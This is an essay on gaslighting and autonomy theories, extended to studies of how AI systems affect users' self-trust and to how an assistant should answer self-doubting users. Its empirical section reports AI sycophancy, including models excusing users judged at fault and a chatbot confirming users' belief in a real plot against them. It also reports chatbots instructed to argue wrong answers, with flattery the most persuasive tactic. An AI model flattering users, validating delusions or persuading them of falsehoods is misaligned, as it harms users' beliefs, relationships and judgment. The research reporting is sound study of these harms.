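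Writers on medicine have the same disagreement. Alexandra Fuss, a psychologist who studied how heavy caseloads contribute to "medical gaslighting", argues in an interview in Harvard Gazette's *You went to the doctor and came out feeling worse* (2025) that using the word for doctors who intend no harm leaves less room for compassion toward them. The Polyphony's *Whose Body is it Anyway?* (2025) also uses it for such doctors, on the grounds that what matters is that patients come to doubt their own reality. Barnes (2023), in *Trust, Distrust, and ‘Medical Gaslighting’*, finds the concept hard to apply and easy to overuse, and proposes analysing disputed testimony with the philosopher Katherine Hawley's theory of trust instead.

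The effects on patients are clearer than the terminology. Rutgers Health's *When Doctors Dismiss Symptoms, Patients Suffer Lasting Harm* describes a research review led by Allyson Bontempo. She reports that patients whose doctors dismissed their symptoms wondered whether they were making them up. The review also found shame, avoidance of medical care and loss of trust in clinicians. The doctor's wife also doubts herself, but she never stops trusting her doctor, which makes her doubt harder to overcome.

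Intent matters when we decide how much to blame someone, but what the doctor's wife has lost does not depend on what her husband wanted. Benson could therefore use the case whether or not it counts as gaslighting.

### Answerable but not a source of reasons

Daventry rejects Abramson's definition because people who are not manipulating anyone can contribute to gaslighting. Suppose the junior academic holds firm until a trusted friend, meaning to help, tells her that such things happen all the time and that women had better get used to them. The friend's remark may change her mind.

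Daventry proposes that gaslighting makes a person falsely believe that she is not a source of reasons in some domain. A person sees herself as a source of epistemic reasons if she treats what she perceives and remembers as grounds for belief. She sees herself as a source of moral reasons if she thinks her wishes, boundaries and rights give people grounds for treating her in certain ways. Paula stops seeing herself as a source of epistemic reasons but still sees herself as a source of moral ones. She would object if Gregory simply took her jewels, which is why he needs a trick. The junior academic never doubts that the slap happened, but she comes to think her colleague's comfort matters more than her objection to it.

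Daventry uses both cases against Benson's claim that such victims no longer feel competent to answer for their conduct. Paula's belief that she stole the watch helps Gregory's plan work. The junior academic drops her complaint because she thinks she owes the man sympathy. If anything, both women hold themselves answerable for too much. Daventry concludes that the victims must lack some other attitude.

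The objection is weaker in Paula's case than in the junior academic's. Benson's condition is about competence, and people can accept blame because they think they are incompetent. Paula might tell her friends that she must have taken the watch and cannot explain why. She takes responsibility, but she does not think she has an explanation worth hearing. If someone asks the junior academic why she dropped her complaint, she can readily say that the man is old, that he meant nothing by it and that a fuss would hurt him. She thinks this is a good answer and that she is well able to give it, so she meets Benson's condition even though her colleagues have taught her to leave herself out of a decision about her own body.

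Daventry explains the damage by arguing that someone who does not see herself as a source of reasons can be moved only by reasons from elsewhere, such as other people or social norms. She is therefore not guiding herself, however responsible she feels. This explanation also applies to people nobody has gaslighted. If the junior academic's upbringing had taught her to keep everyone comfortable, she would have told herself what her colleagues told her, and would never have reported the slap.

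One of Daventry's examples is Jane Mickelson, who told her story on the podcast *Hidden Brain*. Her father and stepmother reacted violently when they were upset, and she learned as a child to put their comfort before her own. In college she went to visit Philip, whom she hardly knew. He drove her to what he said was a fraternity party. It was a wedding reception, and he had told his friends and family that she was his new wife. She played along all weekend, meeting his parents and attending his graduation as his wife. Philip did not threaten her. She told herself that it would soon be over and that objecting wasn't worth the trouble. She eventually told his family the truth.

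Mickelson seems not to have governed herself that weekend, but a content-neutral theorist can reach the same conclusion. She was deeply uncomfortable, and later said "I wasn't me and yet I was". Christman's 2009 test, which asks whether a person is alienated from her commitments, would probably give the same verdict as Daventry's. Mickelson also considered her discomfort and decided that it wasn't worth a scene, so she seems to have treated it as a reason but given it too little weight. If so, Daventry needs to say how much weight is enough, since generous people often give their own comfort very little. Daventry does allow that autonomy comes in degrees and that a person may recognise some of her own reasons while missing others.

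Her account fits the doctor's wife on the epistemic side, since the wife treats her own impressions as symptoms rather than evidence. The wife may have lost nothing on the moral side, because she can think that her wish to see her friends matters as much as anyone's and stay at home only because she fears spoiling the evening. The account also does better than Benson's when the wife sends for another physician to see her feverish child. She treats herself as a source of reasons by relying on her own memory, though she still thinks she is unfit to decide.

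The word "falsely" in Daventry's definition raises the question of whether accurate self-doubt also damages autonomy. Another woman may know that an illness distorts her impressions of other people. Nobody has gaslighted her, because her belief is true. But if people cannot guide themselves without seeing themselves as sources of reasons, her autonomy should suffer just as much. That is plausible if she stops making decisions altogether. If she asks her brother to read her angry letters before she posts them, however, she is using an accurate view of her weakness to run her life. This suggests that a person can discount her own judgment in one domain and remain autonomous, provided she still relies on it in others.

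Daventry develops the positive side of the view in a forthcoming paper, "Autonomy as Self-Respecting Self-Guidance". According to its abstract on PhilPeople, autonomous people recognise and respond to their own moral status, rational capacities and individuality. On this view, the doctor's wife and the junior academic both lack self-respect, but the doctor's wife is wrong about her rational capacities and the junior academic about her moral status.

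### Tightlacing and cults

People can also damage someone's view of herself by expecting too much of her. *Tightlacing and Abusive Normative Address* (Edlich and Archer 2023) calls this tightlacing, after the practice of wearing a corset so tight that it reshapes the body. A tightlacer intentionally or foreseeably leads someone to accept a mistaken view of herself that seems to justify excessive demands on her.

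In their main example, a ten-year-old boy complains angrily at dinner about his teacher. Afterwards his father asks why he has to make his tired mother feel even worse, and tells him to keep his "ridiculous anger" to himself. This demand makes sense only if a child can control his feelings completely, which the father never claims. By apologising, the boy accepts that assumption along with the rebuke. In another example, a monk who struggles with celibacy asks his abbot for help, and the abbot tells him, perhaps sincerely, that a good monk does not find celibacy a burden.

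Edlich and Archer contrast tightlacing with gaslighting, which they limit to attacks on a person's trust in her ability to know things. Gaslighting disorients its victim, whereas tightlacing gives the victim a precise standard and treats him as competent to meet it. By this distinction, the junior academic's colleagues do both. When they tell her "Don't be so sensitive", they question her judgment. When they ask her to have sympathy for the man, they accept that he slapped her and demand that she put up with it.

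Tightlacing is awkward for Benson because the boy may still feel worthy to answer for his conduct. He may feel answerable for every flash of temper and believe that he could have prevented it. McLeod's upper limit on self-trust fits his case better, since he trusts his self-control more than his record supports. Daventry's account also partly explains his case if the boy comes to believe that his distress gives nobody a reason to do anything. But it would not explain the case of a woman whose moralistic colleague persuades her that she can avoid even the smallest moral lapse, because she is mistaken about what she can do and may not doubt that she matters.

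Metz's *Unlearning Agency* (2025) uses the American cult Heaven's Gate to describe a more thorough kind of damage. Several of the cult's male members wanted surgical castration to leave human desires behind, and flipped a coin for the chance to go first. A psychiatrist who examined one member found no psychosis and judged his wish authentic and long-standing. Metz argues that the members had nevertheless undergone a "reverse agential education", which taught them to stop thinking of themselves as people who could or should make decisions. They followed instructions in a notebook on how large to make their pancakes and how to cut them. Partners supervised their phone calls when they were away from the group, and they took new names that nearly all ended in the same three letters.

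According to Metz, the members lost their belief in their own competence and much of their sense of being separate individuals. He thinks that believing that one is a competent agent is part of being one in the full sense, and that people who have entirely lost this belief may not be morally responsible for what they do. He regards gaslighting as one way of causing this loss, though it usually leaves more of the victim's sense of self intact.

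Like a weak substantive theorist, Metz can explain the harm without condemning what the members believed or wanted. A nun who vows obedience may still be able to assess her convent's plans for herself, and a group whose beliefs were all true could damage its members as badly as Heaven's Gate did. But he also says the damage lies in how members acquire their beliefs, which is close to Christman's view. A content-neutral theorist could therefore say that isolation and fear had prevented the members from reflecting properly. To go beyond that explanation, Metz needs his claim that believing in one's competence is part of competence. He calls this claim highly plausible but offers little argument for it. The doctor's wife may be a counterexample when she deals capably with a sick child while thinking herself unfit to do so.

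Metz also draws on Alexandra Stein's research into how people leave cults. A small connection that the group does not control often helps them, such as a secret friendship by telephone, banned music, or another member to whom they can admit their doubts. Metz takes this to show that they recover by relearning that they are competent individuals. The finding fits Bagnoli's account equally well, since each of these connections also ends their isolation, and the research Metz cites does not separate the two effects.

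## Studies of how AI systems affect people's confidence in their own judgment

Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to test whether using an AI system changes how much people trust their own judgment. The question is related to philosophical work on gaslighting, which takes its examples from films, memoirs and interviews with victims. Most of the AI studies date from 2025 and 2026. They rely heavily on rating scales, which often don't measure what Govier, McLeod or Benson had in mind.

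Suppose a self-employed plumber is filling in her tax return. She may be 70% sure that she can deduct the cost of her van, which is confidence in one answer. She may also think she is good at tax returns, which is a belief about her ability. If she trusts herself in McLeod's sense, she is optimistic about her competence and integrity, and she will rely on both when an accountant suggests a deduction she considers dishonest. If she has self-worth in Benson's sense, she regards herself as fit to explain the return to an inspector. She could become much less sure about the van, and look up the rule, without losing her belief in her ability, her self-trust or her self-worth.

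Researchers do not always distinguish confidence in a judgment from self-trust and self-worth. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, found six conceptions of the self in them. Experiments on AI advice mostly measure people's confidence in single answers or belief in their ability at a task. Evidence about self-trust and self-worth comes mainly from studies of real conversations, in which researchers have to infer users' attitudes from what they type.

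### Confidence that moves toward the AI's

In an experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), *As Confidence Aligns*, 270 American adults guessed whether people earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts such as age, occupation and weekly hours. Each participant answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 more alone. They used a slider to give each answer and their confidence in it, from 51% to 100%. In the middle stage, they answered before seeing the AI's prediction and an estimate of the probability that it was correct. The AI was right about 32 of its 40 questions, and its estimates averaged 80.4%.

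The researchers measured how far each person's average confidence was from 80.4%. This gap shrank by about 0.4 of a standard deviation in the middle stage, and in the last stage, without the AI, it was still about 0.3 of a standard deviation smaller than at the start. Some people who had been more confident than the AI became less confident, and some who had been less confident became more so. The effect did not depend significantly on whether the AI advised the participant, acted as an equal partner or made the decision while the participant watched.

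The participants' own answers, given without help, were right about 64% of the time, and this stayed much the same in all three stages. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward its confidence level made their self-assessment less accurate. At the start, more accurate people were slightly more confident, but this connection disappeared in the later stages. McLeod requires self-trust to be justified, but here people's confidence changed in response to a number that was not evidence of their own skill.

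When participants learned after each question whether they had been right, the gap in the last stage no longer differed significantly from the gap at the start. Without this feedback, most of the change remained.

The design leaves some doubt about the cause. Everyone worked with the same AI, so no group answered all 120 questions alone or worked with an AI that was less sure of itself. Unusually high or low ratings often drift toward the middle when people repeat a task, which may account for part of the change, although the gap did narrow when the AI appeared. The session was meant to take about half an hour, and "afterwards" means the next 40 questions. Someone who rates her guesses about strangers' incomes at 75% instead of 68% has become more confident in those guesses but has not necessarily changed her opinion of herself.

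Feedback also affects how much people rely on an AI that is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments using puzzles that people often get wrong, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants answered 30 questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a chatbot, for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed some chatbots to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. Participants who learned the correct answer after each discussion relied on the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21%. Without that information, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that was always right persuaded them 38%.

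Paula in *Gaslight* also faced a consistently wrong source that she could not check. But giving way on a puzzle is often reasonable. The first two experiments measured persuasion on the question each participant had been least sure of, and someone who is nearly guessing loses little by listening to an argument. The last two experiments used questions people had been confident about, and chatbots still persuaded them. In the fourth experiment, participants relied on chatbots 83% of the time and on human advisors 65% of the time. Of the strategies advisors used, flattery was most closely associated with success.

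### Doubt, delegation and silence

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, tested whether people who doubt themselves ask an AI for help more often. They asked 200 Americans to plan four events, such as a dinner party and a staff retreat. Before and after planning each event, participants rated their confidence in planning it from 1 to 7. They could ask to see a plan that ChatGPT had produced earlier. Participants who asked tended to have less confidence in themselves and more in the AI, while those who declined became more confident in themselves.

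People chose whether to ask, so these results cannot show how the advice affected them. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and those who received it ended up more confident in both the AI and themselves. The researchers had removed an important step from each of ChatGPT's plans. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but often did not notice the missing step.

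These ratings come closer to measuring people's beliefs about their own ability than those in the income experiment, but the question is ambiguous. Someone who says she was confident in planning the party may mean that she is a good planner, or only that the plan looks good. If she means the first, she has taken credit for work that was partly ChatGPT's. Either way, the advice made people think better of themselves, unlike the diagnosis in the case of the doctor's wife.

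Koch's *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reviews other evidence that people judge themselves by what they produce with an AI. In two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, people solved logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. Those who used a chatbot scored about three points above the norm in the first experiment but overestimated their scores by about four points. The weakest performers overrate themselves most in many studies without AI, but this difference between weak and strong performers shrank or vanished with the chatbot.

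Self-doubt also seems to matter less to delegation than people's opinion of the AI. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images. For each of 7,200 decisions, the participant either accepted the AI's output or worked independently. The best predictor of their choices was how accurate they thought the AI was. The paper's abstract reports that self-confident people relied on the AI somewhat less even when their opinion of it was the same, but its introduction reports no such effect.

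People also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. If a participant's estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, her estimate at the start of the next was three or four points higher, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. Someone who lets a chatbot plan her holiday because it corrected her grammar well has made a mistake about the chatbot, but she hasn't necessarily lost any trust in herself.

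Self-confidence may matter more to how people treat advice once they have it. Koch describes a survey by H.-P. Lee and colleagues, in which 319 office workers and other professionals reported 936 examples of using AI at work. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. The survey cannot show whether the confidence or the critical thinking came first. An editor may check a chatbot's draft because she is confident, or she may have become confident by checking many drafts.

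Some developers now build systems that withhold advice when it is unlikely to be good. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to such a system. They analysed answers from 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. In one group, the AI advised on every decision. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its input would be useful, and for two decisions the screen read "No advice available." The researchers picked those two decisions at random, so the missing advice was unrelated to the question or the participant.

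People who considered themselves skilled with money accepted later advice more often if the AI had sometimes been silent (53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% otherwise). The other participants accepted it slightly less often (68.1%, compared with 73.4%). The difference depended on how skilled people thought they were, and their actual accuracy did not explain it. The researchers suggest that constantly weighing advice tires people who trust their own opinion.

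This experiment is not a good test of whether a system that declines to help leaves people feeling incompetent. The AI stayed silent only twice in about fifteen minutes, and the instructions had given participants a flattering explanation, that it speaks when it has something to add. The experiment did not test a chatbot that refuses because it judges the user unable to handle the answer, which would send a different message.

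### Replies that agree too readily

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with its users when agreement is not warranted. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) includes an extreme version, a test assistant instructed to make the user feel "confident, validated and affirmed", never to tell her that she is wrong, and to back down whenever she objects. Unlike Gregory, who wanted Paula to doubt her memory, this assistant would confirm whatever Paula remembered, including the theft she did not commit.

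Ordinary chatbots have no such instructions, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found a strong tendency in the same direction. They tested 11 leading models of the time, which endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be at fault, but on average the models cleared them in 51% of cases.

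Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how such replies affect people. In the first, 804 participants read about a quarrel and one AI reply, and rated the quarrel from the point of view of the person who had described it. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot designed to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

People who talked to the sycophantic version about their own conflict rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, but participants there were judging someone else's behaviour. The sycophantic chatbot's replies mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain these effects.

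Both experiments compare two kinds of chatbot, and neither includes a group that had no conversation. In the first, the comparison reply agreed with the forum that the person was at fault, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a better comparison for this purpose, a chatbot that presents several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing.

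An AI's agreement can mislead people even without praise. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that when an AI chose information to suit the user's hypothesis, people became more confident in the hypothesis but got no closer to the truth. These users may reason carefully. If a user suspects that her neighbour's new fence caused her damp wall, and the chatbot lists the ways fences cause damp, she has more evidence than before but can't see how the AI selected it.

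The sycophancy experiments measure how sure people are of one belief or one verdict, and do not show that people come to think themselves better judges in general. Becoming surer that she was right does not reduce a person's self-worth as Benson defines it. Westlund, however, requires an autonomous person to remain open to criticism, and a user who is less willing to hear the other side or apologise after the conversation may have become less open. The conflicts were fairly minor, though, and participants reported their intentions immediately after the conversation, with no check on whether they later apologised.

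Allen worried that a flattered person would come to depend on praise. The participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The paper's title calls this dependence, but wanting to return after one pleasant conversation is much weaker than the dependence Allen had in mind.

### Deference in real conversations

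To find people who rely on an AI for their decisions, researchers have to study how people use chatbots outside the laboratory. The largest such study is *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), which uses 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, Claude models rated the conversations and summarized groups of similar ones. In tests, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human rater's on a four-level scale.

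The study defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. A conversation seldom reveals a person's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation has this potential if a user asks Claude whether to leave her husband and accepts the answer without giving any view of her own.

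Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude's replies might seriously distort a user's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. Some users showed signs of having acted on a distorted belief (0.048%) or in a way that was not true to their values (0.018%). The researchers regard these as minimum figures, because people may never return to the conversation to report what happened.

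According to the summaries, some users sent messages to partners or relatives exactly as Claude had written them. Others asked it whether they had behaved well, or whether a boyfriend was abusive, and accepted its answer. In the conversations with the most severe dependence, users asked what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first, and made remarks such as "my brain cannot hold structure alone". The phrases in the summaries are paraphrases of what users wrote, not exact quotations.

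Hardly any of this research measures self-trust directly. Sharma and colleagues stress that disempowerment, as they define it, concerns how things turn out and not a person's abilities. Their concern for whether actions fit a person's own values is closer to Frankfurt and Christman than to McLeod. They treat heavy reliance on Claude as a possible sign that a user trusts her own judgment less. Users also wanted verdicts on their own worth, though less often than on other people's character. A user who asks a chatbot whether she is a good person may trust its opinion over her own, or she may want comfort, as people often do when they ask friends the same question, and a transcript may not show which.

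Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and said things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The first remark resembles Jane Mickelson's description of the weekend she spent pretending to be Philip's wife. The second comes from someone who still trusts her intuition, perhaps more than before. The method can detect this kind of harm only when a user expresses something like regret, so it is likely to miss the users who have lost the most confidence in themselves, who might be grateful for the advice, as the doctor's wife would have been for her husband's.

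Users were also often satisfied at the time. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were rated positively more often than average. Ratings were lower than average when users had acted in ways that did not fit their values, but higher when they had adopted distorted beliefs. In some of those conversations, people who thought others were spying on them asked whether they were crazy, and Claude assured them that they had uncovered a real plot. Claude did the reverse of what Gregory did to Paula, encouraging people to rely on their judgment when they had good reason to question it.

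The share of conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This does not show that individual users became more deferential, because the people who choose to rate their conversations may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

Lasting deference seems more likely with companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 Replika and Character.AI conversations donated by 110 adults. They excluded conversations that were only role-play, since a character's helplessness is not evidence that the user is helpless. They found at least one sign of emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations, though only 9.8% of users' messages contained one. Signs of harm to users or their relationships appeared in 10.5%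 of the conversations.

The researchers count handing important judgments over to the chatbot as a form of overreliance, and they found deference and reduced confidence in personal judgment in the conversations. This is the closest any of these studies comes to the loss that Govier and McLeod describe. But the finding is qualitative, and the 63.2% figure also covers many other behaviours, such as expecting care from the chatbot and repeatedly seeking its support. The donors were also self-selected, since only 167 of the 303 people in the original survey agreed to share their conversations.

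Emotional support from a chatbot may strengthen people's judgment too. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, studied Reddit posts by people who discuss their lives with chatbots. Some used the chatbots to rehearse difficult conversations or think through their own beliefs. Someone who practises telling her father that she is changing career, and then tells him, has probably gained some confidence in answering for herself. In other posts, people described emotional dependence or worried that a chatbot's validation was feeding a delusion. The study did not measure confidence, and people who post about their chatbots may differ from those who don't.

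None of these studies shows that using AI causes a lasting loss of self-trust. Most of the experiments lasted one session, and *Who's in Charge?* did not follow users across conversations. Some of the companion users had talked to their chatbots for months, but half of the 63 whose records had usable dates had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less.

It is also uncertain whether relying on AI lowers people's confidence or low confidence leads them to rely on AI. In the event-planning experiment, people with less confidence in themselves were more likely to ask for advice before the AI had given them any. Someone who tells Claude that she can't make a decision without it may have felt the same about her mother or her husband a year earlier. Claude may have made her more dependent, taken their place, or helped her cope on a bad day, and her messages could look the same in each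 case.

A longer experiment would help separate these possibilities. Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, who gave nearly a thousand students access to AI tutors over a school term. One tutor raised students' scores by 48% while they used it, but once they had to work without it, they did 17% worse than other students. A second tutor, with safeguards to protect learning, largely avoided this loss. Koch suggests that such students may also lose track of how well they can do alone. To find out, researchers could repeat this kind of experiment and ask students, before the term and some months after it, how willing they are to rely on their own judgment when nobody is there to check it.

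## Whether an AI could respect these conditions without judging what users want

Although no study has shown that AI causes a lasting loss of self-trust, developers already have to decide how an assistant should answer people who doubt themselves. If a user mentions that she is hopeless with money, the reply will leave her opinion alone, question it or confirm it. Weak substantive accounts seem to suit an assistant that serves people with very different values, because they don't restrict what an autonomous person can want. An assistant could act on them by trying not to undermine a user's trust in herself, by treating her as someone entitled to answer for her choices, or by trying to build up her sense of her own worth.

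Benson, Govier, McLeod and Westlund were writing about dealings between people. The division into three policies is not theirs, and they might dispute extending their theories to an AI assistant.

### Two emails

Judith and Pauline work for a chain of garden centres, and their manager has put them both forward for promotion to regional manager. Each asks an AI assistant to help her write an email withdrawing. Judith explains that the job means two nights a week away and she would rather be at home with her children. Pauline explains that the job involves many decisions and her partner says she can't be trusted to make them. The same short, polite email would suit both requests.

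| Theory behind the assistant | Reply to Judith | Reply to Pauline | What the assistant has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-neutral | Writes the email | Writes the email, unless something seems to have stopped her from thinking the matter over | How each woman reached her decision |
| Weak substantive | Writes the email | Writes the email and takes up the claim that she can't be trusted with decisions | What each woman's reason implies about her view of herself |
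| Strong substantive | Asks whether she is withdrawing because she thinks mothers belong at home | Questions the withdrawal because she is letting her partner rule on her career | Whether the preference, or the norm behind it, is one that autonomy allows |

If Pauline's partner shouts at her until she agrees with him, her reflection is hardly free, and Christman's test gives the content-neutral assistant a reason to raise the subject. But if he is gentle, and she trusts him and thinks he has seen her make mistakes, she is in much the same position as the doctor's wife in Benson's example, and the test gives the assistant no reason to do more than write the email.

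A strong theorist might not question what Judith wants, since wanting to be with one's children is not a wish to be subservient. For Stoljar, it matters whether Judith has absorbed the norm that mothers belong at home. The assistant cannot tell from her one sentence, so it must ask her or guess. It would probably not ask a father who sent the same sentence.

None of the three theories implies that the assistant should refuse. Daventry separates the authority to govern oneself from success in doing so, so on that view an assistant can think Pauline falls short of autonomy and still treat the decision as hers. The theories differ on what, if anything, the assistant should add to the email.

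A developer could check whether an assistant is neutral about preferences by changing what the user wants and keeping her reason the same. Suppose Pauline asks for help accepting the promotion, because her partner says she can't be trusted with decisions and he has decided that they need the money. A weak substantive assistant should address his claim that she can't be trusted in this case too. If it does so only when she turns the job down, it is reacting to her choice rather than to her view of herself.

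### What the assistant has to judge

An assistant that tries not to undermine self-trust mainly has to judge its own conduct. It needs to notice when a reply would give the user an unsupported reason to doubt herself. If the reply to Pauline begins by praising her for knowing her limits, it confirms her partner's claim without evidence. The assistant can avoid this without knowing whether Pauline makes good decisions, as long as it recognises that it doesn't know.

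The assistant can still criticize a user's work under this policy. If Pauline asks it to check a budget and the total is wrong, it should tell her so. Kirk-Giannini's account of gaslighting helps to show where acceptable criticism ends, because it covers only claims that would be strong evidence of incompetence if they were true. One wrong total is not strong evidence of incompetence, but a remark that she seems to struggle with figures is a claim about her ability.

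Omissions are harder to judge. McLeod's patient Anna came to doubt her grief because nobody responded to it, although nobody contradicted her. If Pauline mentions that she is sad to give up the job and the assistant goes straight to the draft, she may conclude there was nothing to be sad about. The assistant therefore needs some idea of how she will take its silence, which is already a judgment about her. The policy also does nothing to repair damage other people have done.

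Treating the user as entitled to answer for her choices means responding to her reasons as reasons, giving her what she would need to defend her decision, and leaving the decision to her. The assistant might ask Pauline what she herself thinks of the decisions she has made at work, but for Judith it need only write the email. It has no obvious right to hear more of Judith's reasons, and it doesn't have to ask her to explain herself in order to regard her as able to.

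This policy requires very little judgment of the person, because the assistant can give every adult the same standing in advance, much as Ben-Ishai recommends that friends and colleagues do. The assistant still needs some threshold, since it shouldn't treat a nine-year-old or a delirious patient this way. But it can treat Pauline as competent without first finding out whether she feels competent to answer for herself.

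Building up a user's self-worth requires much more, because the assistant has to judge that her opinion of herself is too low, how high it ought to be, and what would raise it. On Benson's 1994 account, Pauline need only regard herself as competent to answer for her conduct. McLeod requires her self-trust to be justified, so the assistant would need to know how competent she is and how reliably she acts on her principles, which it cannot learn from one sentence about her partner.

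An assistant could follow any of these policies without judging whether Judith or Pauline ought to want the promotion. The policies differ in how much the assistant has to know about each person.

### What developers have written

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude's intended values and behaviour, and Anthropic uses it in training the model. It lists autonomy and wellbeing among the things Claude should attend to when it helps someone. Autonomy here means the user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way. In Pauline's case, this suggests that Claude should question her partner's claim and then write the email.

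Wellbeing means the user's long-term flourishing, which Claude should care about without being paternalistic. Askell and colleagues give the example of a user who says that her boss will fire her if she can't fix some code. Claude might notice her stress and consider whether to address it. Pauline's remark about her partner similarly reveals something about her situation, though it is not part of her request.

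OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aimed to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to use and customise the product. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a balance between giving users critical feedback and not steering them with an agenda. An assistant would be steering Pauline if it urged her to take the job, but it would be withholding feedback she could use if it let her partner's claim go unchallenged.

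In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This requires more than non-interference, but Pauline may have the ability without trusting it. A model could explain a regional manager's duties to her clearly and leave her as convinced as before that she should not be making such decisions.

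In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces her judgment with its own and risks paternalism. The model should still consider how she might respond to information she lacks or to a chance to think again. For example, it can mention that she might regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made. Mowshowitz sums up the position as warning people that they are being foolish and then letting them be foolish.

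Both companies appeal to what a person would accept on reflection, which is central to Frankfurt's and Christman's theories. This standard works well for the angry email, because most people who cool down are glad they waited. It might help Judith if she has not thought about how she will feel when her children leave home. But Pauline may think about her partner's opinion for a month and still agree with it. As with the doctor's wife, more reflection does not help someone who has accepted a false view of her own judgment.

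The value of honesty applies more directly to Pauline's case. Under the revised Spec, according to Newsroom America, models should be truthful about what they know and what they are uncertain about. An assistant that follows this can tell Pauline that nothing she has written supports her partner's claim, without needing a theory of autonomy.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. Pauline's case is difficult because reasonable people will disagree about whether an assistant should mention her partner at all. The companies also admit that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. Askell and colleagues say this about Claude, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reports in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully meet the revised Spec.

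Businesses that build on these models can also restrict them. Askell and colleagues say, for example, that Claude should simply follow an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics. If Pauline's employer runs its own assistant on Claude with such an instruction, the assistant might draft her email without addressing what she said about her partner. It can do this without undermining her, but the instruction rules out most attempts to build her up.

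### Diagnosing the user

Suppose an assistant with no such restriction tells Pauline that she seems to have low self-esteem, that her partner may be gaslighting her, and that this is probably affecting her judgment. All of this may be true, and the developers may have meant well, but Benson's physician also meant well when he told his wife that her reactions were symptoms.

Pauline came to the assistant with one authority already telling her that her judgment was poor, and if she trusts the assistant, she now has a second. This gives her a new reason to discount her own views about the job and about her partner, whom she may know to be kind and merely tactless. If the diagnosis is wrong, it comes close to gaslighting on Kirk-Giannini's account. An AI system might not deliberately tell anyone anything in the sense he requires, but Pauline would come to believe the same things.

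Even if the assistant is right that Pauline has low self-esteem, it can harm her by using that diagnosis to dismiss what she says. If she replies that she also dislikes driving and the assistant treats this as more evidence of low self-esteem, it teaches her that she is not, in Daventry's terms, a source of reasons.

A defender of diagnosis could answer that a good friend might say exactly these things, and that Pauline might always be grateful for them. But the friend has watched Pauline make decisions for years and has probably met the partner, while the assistant has read only two sentences. Pauline also knows the friend's faults and can argue with her on equal terms.

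Saying nothing also has drawbacks if Bagnoli is right that indifferent bystanders share responsibility. An assistant that drafts the email without comment may be the only one outside the relationship to hear what Pauline's partner says about her.

The assistant can avoid both faults by discussing the partner's claim instead of Pauline's psychology. It might point out that "can't be trusted with decisions" is a sweeping claim about anyone, and that her manager, who has seen her make decisions, wants to give her a job that involves many of them. Pauline supplied the fact about her manager, and she can dispute the argument built on it. She may answer that he doesn't know about the savings she lost, or that he is desperate to fill the post. If she adds that her partner keeps her bank card and reads her messages, the assistant can call this controlling behaviour and explain where she could get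 help.

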